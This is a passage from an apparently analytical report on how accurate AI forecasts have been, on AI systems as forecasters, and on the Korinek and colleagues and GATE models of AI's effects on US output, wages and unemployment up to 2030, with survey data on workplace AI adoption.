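independent ones. With the five questions in the table and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or fewer than two.

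Todd was writing in October about several forecasts for the end of December. We can tell that a forecast is too low as soon as the real figure passes it, but we can't be sure that one is too high until the date arrives. Todd's $225 billion may well turn out to be an overestimate. So may his six hours for the time horizon, since 80,000 Hours still put it at about three hours in September.

A survey with a fixed list of questions avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on forecasts by 421 people for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40 percent, against an actual 40.7) and on a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. It was too high on one programming test and too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity. They also expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI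 to reach $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion.

The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of these respondents through X and its own newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their good results on benchmarks don't support that date, because people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much the scores matter. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

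Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and found that they had judged the pace of progress about right overall. Experts' large underestimates of AI progress are more recent.

### Politics, jobs and public opinion

Forecasters have done worse on AI's effects on society than on the technology itself. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and then agents. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a great surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifts people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, which mostly did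 not happen.

Nardo sees the same split in *AI 2027*. Its predictions about the technology have been fairly close, but it also predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026, and the main Chinese developers still compete with one another. Nardo thinks this is because forecasters can extrapolate from past gains in AI capabilities, but have no similar trend to show how voters will react to job losses or whether the US and China will negotiate.

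Respondents to the AI Digest's survey made the same kind of mistake. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in 2025, and the real figure was about 0.6 percent.

Company leaders have a poor record on work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, of which five had come due by September. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 was right. The misses include Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by then, and Hinton's about radiologists. The website deliberately picks the loudest claims, so the leaders' usual record is probably better than one in five.

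They also find it hard to act on their own expectations. Meta planned to reorganise around AI agents and cut some teams by 60 percent, then dropped the plan, according to a report described in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve only a little credit, because "not much will change" is usually a safe forecast over 18 months. Their success so far is weak evidence of how accurate they will be if firms start using AI for a tenth of all work.

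### Scoring a 14 percent forecast

Comparing a forecast with the outcome is simple when both are quantities, but a probability needs a scoring rule. The most common is the Brier score. If p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance will score (0.14 − 1)², or 0.74, if it happens and 0.14², or 0.02, if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent gives 0.25 either way.

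Under this rule, forecasters can expect their best score by giving the probability they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and answers p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains that a good average score has two parts, calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a 14 percent chance happen about 14 percent of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains one day in seven, a forecaster who gives rain a 14 percent chance every day is well calibrated but has no resolution, because the forecast is the same for rainy and dry days.

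Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't. Among 100 independent events with a true probability of 14 percent, between 7 and 21 will usually happen. If AI has progressed rapidly by the end of 2030, the economists who gave that a 14 percent chance will score badly, but even well-calibrated forecasters score that badly on about one in seven of their 14 percent forecasts.

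The outcome will still provide some evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance and another gives it 40 percent. If it happens, the evidence favours the second by 40 to 14, or nearly three to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the first by 86 to 60, or about 1.4 to one. Neither result would settle which of them understands AI better. Having 69 economists answer doesn't help, because they are all forecasting the same event.

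Forecasting platforms, which have far more questions, do well on calibration. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas, so a good overall record doesn't guarantee good forecasts of AI.

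A tournament from 2022 shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament looks at the 38 questions that have been settled so far. For four of the AI questions, the two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
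|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each of these AI questions is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the score for answering 50 percent every time. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate every technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues".

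### AI systems as forecasters

AI could soon supply better forecasts. The best-known test of AI forecasting is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Some of its questions come automatically from sources such as financial data, and the rest come from prediction markets and similar platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026 the gap was too small to measure reliably, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

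The comparison has weaknesses. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, argues in *Not So Fast* that many of the market questions can be answered from sports or climate databases. It also points out that an earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, which suggests the model copied them. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the prices they were shown. The market questions may therefore be a poor way to tell good forecasters from weaker ones.

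The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answer the same questions and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Metaculus reports that the AI team scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a score of −0.26 for the summer, which is far too close to zero to call a win for the professionals. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the spring, and four still did in the summer.

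Rankings in open tournaments are harder to interpret. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own AI systems came 33rd out of 1,130 in a spring contest, but was also 33rd, below the middle, among the 54 entrants who had answered most of the questions.

Progress in AI is an exception to this success. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. A possible reason is that good forecasters learn to expect little change. Metaculus tells its own AI systems that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This works for most elections and wars, but in AI the status quo is rapid progress, so someone who expects next year to look like this one will usually underestimate it.

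### Conditional and distant questions

The forecasts that matter most for 2030 are also the hardest to check. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. At most one of those conditions will come true, so at least two of the three sets of forecasts can never be scored. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters.

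A conditional forecast can be correct without showing what causes what. Suppose someone correctly forecasts that unemployment will be higher if firms adopt AI quickly. AI may be replacing workers, or a recession may be causing layoffs and also pushing firms to cut costs with AI. A government deciding whether to slow adoption needs to tell these apart. The Institute's researchers are testing how well AI can identify causes in a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

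Another problem is that the questions in Metaculus's spring contest were all settled within about five months, while 2030 is more than three years away. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to their views on long-run risks, so identifying the most accurate forecasters would not have shown which long-run view to believe. The next questions from that tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

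### How far to move the numbers

The four AI benchmarks from the 2022 tournament give a rough measure of how much more to trust the experts than the superforecasters. For each benchmark, we can divide the probability the experts gave to the actual outcome by the probability the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so the evidence would favour the experts by 65 to one if the questions were independent. But the questions are closely related, and if they amount to only one question, the ratio is nearer three to one.

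In the economic survey, experts gave rapid progress a 16 percent chance and superforecasters gave it 13 percent, so relying entirely on the experts instead of the superforecasters would raise the estimate by only three percentage points. The possibility that both groups' estimates are too low matters more.

It seems reasonable to double the odds of fast progress in forecasts from 2025 or earlier about mathematics, programming and other work on a computer. That would raise a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) to 33 percent (odds of 2 to 4). The odds of the rapid scenario should change less because it also requires very capable robots, and these track records contain almost nothing about robots. Anyone who has already lowered the probability of slow progress because of what AI achieved in 2026 would count much of this evidence twice by making the full adjustment.

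Newer forecasts need less correction because the forecasters have changed their minds too. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. The superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success in 2028, and the experts expect this in 2030. Both dates may still be too late. If AI could complete three-hour tasks at that success rate in September 2026, and the task length doubles every 129 days, it will reach eight hours in about March 2027.

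Company leaders' timelines for new capabilities are useful if they are lengthened. But Todd's rule for lengthening them comes from forecasts of about six months, and applying it to longer forecasts gives a very wide range. Something that a leader in 2026 says is three years away could arrive at any time from 2029 to 2035. The leaders' predictions about jobs deserve much less weight.

The record gives no good reason to raise forecasts of GDP growth or unemployment directly. Those forecasts should change only as much as faster progress in AI would change them, which for most economists is not much. Forecasters should be less confident about politics. This matters most for the self-improvement scenario, because the AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and forecasters have done worst on questions like whether governments will.

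## How a capability scenario turns into output, wages and unemployment

The most detailed attempt to turn a view about AI's capability into a forecast of growth and employment for 2030 is the model that Korinek and colleagues built at Anthropic's research institute. They make assumptions about AI at the start of 2030, calculate US output, wages and unemployment, and compare the results with the path the economy would follow without AI.

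### From tasks to productivity

In the model, the economy consists of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and each task has many instances, such as the review of one particular contract. AI affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs. These employ 62 percent of workers. Seven assumptions define a scenario:

| Assumption | Mid-2026 or earlier evidence | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
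|---|---|---|---|---|
| m: share of all tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| d: share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| a: productivity gain on each instance (natural log) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% in chats, 75% in companies' own software | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 from 1987 to 2017 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
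| Weight of a job search outside one's own group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of the extra workers needed in other occupations that employers advertise for each month | None | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work. The 10 percent is more of a judgement. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, but those firms use it for only some of their work, so Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure. They were also cautious about the gain. An estimate based on conversations with Claude puts it at 1.6, or roughly a fivefold speed-up, while field trials support about a quarter of that.

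In the substantial scenario, the gain is 0.45. Work done with AI is then e^0.45, or 1.57, times as productive and costs 36 percent less. Multiplying the first three assumptions by labour's 60 percent share of income, as Acemoglu did, gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

This is about 3 percent. The figure is the same whether AI does the work alone or helps a person, because only the fall in cost counts.

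Because m and d are always multiplied together, very capable AI that spreads slowly can have the same effect as weaker AI that spreads fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to get "really, really good" but to enter the economy more slowly than people think, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026).

### Why output rises more than productivity

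GDP in the substantial scenario is 8.3 percent above the no-AI path, well over twice the TFP gain. Most of the difference comes from extra capital, such as computers, buildings and power plants.

When AI takes over a task completely, the money that paid a worker goes to the owners of the machines instead. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of all tasks, and it does three quarters of those (9 percent of all tasks) without a worker. New tasks for people offset a quarter of that loss, so a net 6.75 percent of labour's tasks pass to capital. Firms need more capital to do them, which raises the net return on capital from 6.5 to 7.0 percent a year. The higher return attracts more investment, until the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been.

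Growth accounting splits a rise in output into the contributions of TFP, capital and labour, with capital and labour weighted by their shares of income. In logs, the substantial scenario gives

0.0305 + 0.42 × 0.129 − 0.58 × 0.008 = 0.080

which is a rise of 8.3 percent. The first term is TFP. The second is the extra capital, weighted by capital's average share, and it accounts for about two thirds of the total. The third is a small loss because slightly fewer people have jobs.

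### The three scenarios in 2030

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP compared with the no-AI path | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock compared with the no-AI path | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
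| Wages in cognitive occupations compared with the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations compared with the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment overall (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, because they start from the same measurements in mid-2026. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

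After inflation, cognitive workers in the substantial scenario would earn over 5 percent more in 2030 than in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, they would earn about 6 percent less. Anthropic's companion page describes cognitive wages in the substantial scenario as "essentially flat", and Nolan reports that they stall, but they are flat only compared with the no-AI path, on which wages grow by 1.67 percent a year.

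### Why office workers lose while others gain

Builders gain in this model because their work becomes the scarce part of a growing economy, even though AI doesn't make them any faster. In Anthropic's example, AI produces designs and permits more quickly, so more construction projects go ahead, and each needs builders. Office workers could move into these jobs and close the wage gap between the two groups, but not quickly.

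Whether office work shrinks depends on how much more of it people buy when it gets cheaper. If a lawyer with AI reviews contracts k times as fast and the price falls in proportion, the total hours that lawyers spend on reviews are multiplied by

k^(σ − 1)

where σ measures how strongly demand responds to the price. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. If AI doubles a lawyer's speed, clients then order 41 percent more reviews, and the firm needs 29 percent fewer hours. If σ were 1.5, the number of reviews would almost triple and the firm would need 41 percent more hours. Published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, and some of the economists who reviewed the model doubted that the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. The growing number of radiologists is one reason to take this doubt seriously. Automation is different from faster work, though, because the lawyer's hours on an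 automated review fall to zero however many reviews clients order.

In normal times, about one in seven unemployed Americans who find work switch between cognitive and non-cognitive occupations. Among those who lost cognitive jobs, 10 percent of managers and professionals leave cognitive work when they find a new job, compared with 28 percent of sales and office staff. In the substantial scenario, about 2.5 percent of all workers have to leave cognitive work by 2030, including about 1.8 percent who have found other jobs by then and 0.7 percent who are still looking.

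The two groups are very broad, and the cognitive one includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, whose work is largely physical or face to face. Anthropic's companion page suggests that a displaced programmer might become a nurse, but in the model nurses belong to the group that is losing jobs. The model also assumes that everyone in a group earns the same wage, so a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as an experienced one. In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs usually take a pay cut of 10 to 20 percent, so the model understates their losses.

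### What it would cost to compensate them

Workers as a whole earn almost exactly as much in the extreme scenario as they would without AI. They receive 45 percent of a GDP that is 1.32 times as large, or about 60 percent of no-AI GDP, the same share they would receive without AI. Capital owners receive nearly the whole gain, and their income is 81 percent higher.

Cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their combined income, because there are fewer jobs and the jobs pay less. Without AI, they would have earned 62 percent of all wages, or about 37 percent of GDP, so the loss is 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP. Since the economy is a third larger with AI, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP with AI would make up for the loss. That is roughly the share of GDP that the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The economy's total gain is 32 percent of no-AI GDP, so about 21 percent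 would be left over after the transfer.

The gains do not always exceed the losses by so much. Korinek and colleagues also tried a case in which AI has the same reach, use and gain as in the substantial scenario. In this case, however, 90 percent of its use is automation, no new tasks appear, changing occupation is as hard as in the extreme scenario, and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. Moderately useful AI that replaces people could therefore be politically harder to manage than very powerful AI, because compensating the workers who lose out would leave little for anyone else.

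### The supply of capital and the speed of wages

Two assumptions shared by all three scenarios have a large effect on the results. The first is how much more capital people supply when the return on it rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. The table shows the results for other values, all as percentage differences from the no-AI path.

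| Rise in capital for a 1% rise in its rental price | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4 | −1.6 | +21.3 | −9.2 |
| 3% (used in the scenarios) | +8.3 | +2.1 | +32.4 | +9.7 |
| 6% | +9.1 | +3.7 | +37.2 | +18.3 |
| Unlimited | +10.0 | +5.6 | +43.3 | +30.1 |

If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and workers get less. The average wage can then fall even though AI has made the economy more productive. Without extra capital, GDP in the substantial scenario would rise only by the TFP gain of about 3 percent.

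The value of 3 looks high for such a short period, and the paper concedes that saving at historical rates for five years would imply a lower one. The US capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, or some $117 trillion in 2030. Adding 13.8 percent would take $16 trillion, or $4.6 trillion a year from mid-2026. The four biggest spenders on data centres plan to invest less than $0.75 trillion in 2026. The extreme scenario needs $66 trillion, about twice a year's GDP. Korinek and colleagues reply that automated office work mostly needs computing power, which companies can build in a year or two and finance from all over the world. Chips are also getting cheaper, which would reduce the investment needed. Still, the GDP figures are probably too high for the AI they assume, unless that AI needs much less capital than the workers it replaces.

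The second assumption is how quickly cognitive wages adjust when demand for cognitive workers falls. In the scenarios, half of the gap between the actual wage and the one that would keep everyone employed remains after a year. Other speeds give very different results in the extreme scenario:

| Share of the wage gap left after a year | Cognitive wage compared with the no-AI path | Other wages compared with the no-AI path | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, overall |
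|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 50% (used in the scenarios) | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | +25.8% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 90% | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

Economists don't agree on how flexible wages are. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests that weaker demand for workers would lead to unemployment more than to lower wages, but the pay of new hires adjusts almost at once. A forecast of unemployment in 2030 is therefore a poor guide to the harm to office workers unless it comes with a forecast of their wages, because unemployment could be 3 percent even if their pay had fallen by more than 40 percent.

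### What the public's answers imply

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how often people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Of those surveyed, 52 percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business at a profit with no employees. For the same date, 39 percent expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, while 40 percent thought it never would.

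The median respondent expected AI to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job. The researchers put each respondent's answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent, which is close to the substantial scenario.

The 8.6 percent isn't a public forecast, because nobody asked respondents about GDP, and only 3,259 of them answered all the questions the calculation needs. The researchers also gave each of the eight tasks the same weight, so writing routine emails counts as much as winning a Nobel Prize. When they asked people in cognitive jobs about their own work, the median answer was that AI could do 27 percent of it by 2030, compared with 71 percent by the list of tasks. Using the 27 percent would lower m from 0.44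 to 0.17. If AI did 40 percent of that work, it would do about 7 percent of all work, which is between the modest and substantial scenarios. People may well judge their own jobs better than AI's chances of winning a Nobel Prize, but they may also overestimate how hard they are to replace.

### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's omissions make the effects of AI look too small. The model assumes that robots do not improve, so automation does not threaten the jobs that displaced office workers move into. It also assumes that research speeds up only because a richer economy spends more on it. Even in the extreme scenario, this adds 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, which the paper calls a lower bound. More than one reviewer thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model can include the effects of self-improving AI only through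 the gain it assumes on each task.

Other simplifications make the outcome look too smooth. The model assumes that firms can sell everything they produce, but office workers who lose their income would spend less, and the businesses they buy from might then lay off staff too. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) recommends taxes and public spending as the remedy, because interest rates are a blunt tool for a slump that begins with one group of workers. The model leaves out this remedy, along with recessions and financial crises. Axios adds political obstacles to the list, such as opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI.

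The model's reviewers included Acemoglu and the labour economist David Autor. Several reviewers pointed out that AI could raise the return on capital and make the two groups' wages diverge, so Korinek and colleagues added both effects. Without these effects, the model could not have shown how office workers might lose out even as the country gets richer.

### Economists' 4 percent and the model's 15

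If AI progresses rapidly, the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect growth of around 4 percent a year, which Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* compares to the boom after the Second World War. The extreme scenario has 15.4 percent. A large part of this gap comes from measuring growth over different periods. The survey's figure for 2030 is an average over five years, while the 15.4 percent is growth in the last of those years alone. We can calculate the five-year average for each scenario from its GDP in 2030:

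| Forecast or scenario | Average yearly growth, start of 2025 to start of 2030 | Growth in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | Not asked |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 3.7% | Not asked |
| Modest | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 7.9% | 15.4% |

On the same measure, the AI experts' forecast matches the substantial scenario, and the economists' forecast is a little below it. The extreme scenario is about twice as high.

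The remaining gap is harder to explain because economists expect less growth from the more capable AI. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most physical and cognitive tasks, while the extreme scenario has no advanced robots. One reason for the gap is that the survey's AI may arrive late in 2030 and spread slowly, whereas the extreme scenario assumes wide use by the start of that year.

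Slow adoption is only part of the explanation, however. The median economist expects AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours in the rapid case, close to the extreme scenario's 30 percent of tasks, although the measures differ because AI can assist with an hour of work without doing much of it. If AI raised productivity on 24 percent of tasks by the modest scenario's 0.30, TFP would rise by 0.6 × 0.24 × 0.30, or about 4 percent. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), economists expect TFP growth to rise from 1 to 2 percent a year in the rapid case, which would add about 5 percent to TFP over five years. Their forecasts are therefore consistent with AI assisting with a quarter of all work and raising productivity there about as much as it did in early trials. The extreme scenario assumes that AI more than doubles productivity wherever people use it. Evidence on how much time agents save in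 ordinary jobs, after subtracting the time spent checking their work, would do more to settle this disagreement than another count of AI users.

Economists also expect many displaced workers to stop looking for work. The model doesn't allow for this, because its labour force grows at the same rate with or without AI. This partly explains why unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in the model's extreme scenario, while economists forecast 6 percent. Together, their forecasts of participation and unemployment imply that rapid progress would leave about 4 percent fewer people in work than they otherwise expect. In the model, employment falls by less than 1 percent in the substantial scenario and by about 8 percent in the extreme one. So economists who expect growth like that in the substantial scenario expect much larger job losses than the model projects.

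The last difference is over bottlenecks, or weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI researchers disagree mainly because economists take weak links more seriously. Coey's example is a paper by Jones and Tonetti, which finds that AI might raise output by 4 percent by 2040. The Anthropic model, which Jones also worked on, includes weak links too, but the extreme scenario gives 32 percent by 2030 because it assumes that AI removes many of them in less than four years.

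Ben Moll, another reviewer, doubts that this can happen. He argues that explosive growth needs five things at once: AI has to spread faster than any earlier technology, people have to keep spending on what it makes cheap, demand has to absorb all the new output, there has to be no major cyber incident that destroys trust, and AI has to improve itself. The extreme scenario assumes the rapid spread, probably depends on self-improvement, and leaves out the risk of a cyber incident.

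Moll has put money on this view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports that Moll and an ally staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, his side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. They probably think the chance is higher than that, since winning $240,000 would matter less in a country that had just become so much richer.

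### A model in which growth pays for better AI

Korinek and colleagues make assumptions about how capable AI will be, but in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, AI's capability depends on investment. Investment pays for computing power and research. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, AI workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. In the technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise people's consumption over time. The paper covers two extremes for displaced workers, who either move smoothly into the remaining tasks or never work again.

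Growth in GATE is even faster than in the extreme scenario. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. When Potlogea and Ho added cautious investors, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who can't change tasks, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

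In both models, growth accelerates long before AI can do everything, and for a similar reason. A country can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people, so output grows faster once machines can do people's work. But in GATE, firms use AI for a task as soon as it can do it, which in the Anthropic model's terms means d is always close to 1. GATE also treats AI as a perfect substitute for a worker, even in jobs that would need a robot.

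GATE's early results were badly wrong. Its standard settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. A simpler explanation is that investors expected firms to adopt AI slowly, a delay that GATE leaves out. Potlogea and Ho also tested two other explanations. Letting companies capture only part of the value of their research barely changed the initial investment, and adding cautious investors as well cut it only from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model at Epoch AI's request, called some of its assumptions about costs controversial but thought that writing them down gave economists "a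 starting point to argue about".

Epoch AI advises against reading GATE's results as precise predictions. The Anthropic model is more useful for 2030, because its most doubtful assumptions are numbers that can be checked against surveys and company records within a year or two. GATE is better suited to the longer run, when investment will have had time to respond to what AI can do.

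## What adoption, productivity, jobs and market prices show so far

By the end of 2026, AI was spreading quickly through American workplaces, but national productivity and unemployment were still within their usual ranges. Researchers can now compare the Anthropic model's inputs with surveys of how people use AI, and its outputs with official statistics on productivity and jobs.

### How many firms and workers use AI

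The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The bureau then began asking about AI use in any part of the business, which immediately raised the figure. On this broader measure, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

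The question changed again in October, when an executive order led the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many businesses.

Workers report more use than firms do. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that 40.5 percent of employed adults used generative AI for work in August 2026. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports that a Census Bureau survey of workers put AI use at about 55 percent. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which 28 percent used AI at least weekly. These surveys cover different tools and frequencies of use.

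Firm size explains much of the remaining gap. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025 in which 18 percent of firms used AI but 78 percent of people worked at a firm that did. The share of firms counts a bank with 100,000 employees the same as a café. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees, which use AI the most, make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

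Firm size explains only part of the gap. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the share from 18 percent to 32 percent, still far below 78 percent. Allen suggests that the Census wording may lead firms to report only substantial use, while the executives surveyed for the 78 percent figure may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

### How much of the work involves AI

The share of firms that use AI understates how many people work at such firms, but it greatly overstates how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI for anything in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey and found that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business areas, most often sales and marketing.

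| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job, August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Firms that use AI, early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Work hours spent using generative AI, August 2026 | 5.3% |
| Work hours saved by generative AI, August 2026 | 2.1% |
| Work tasks done with AI, mid-2026 (Korinek and colleagues' estimate) | 1.4% |

If 40.5 percent of workers use AI and their use takes up 5.3 percent of all work hours, the average user spends about 13 percent of the working week with it. That is four and a half hours of the average 34.4-hour private-sector week, and it saves the user a little under two hours. Executives use AI even less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found an average of 1.5 hours a week.

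*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". An earlier version of the paper found that in 80 percent of occupations at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Two people with the same job may therefore use it very differently, which suggests that many workers could use AI more even if the technology did not improve.

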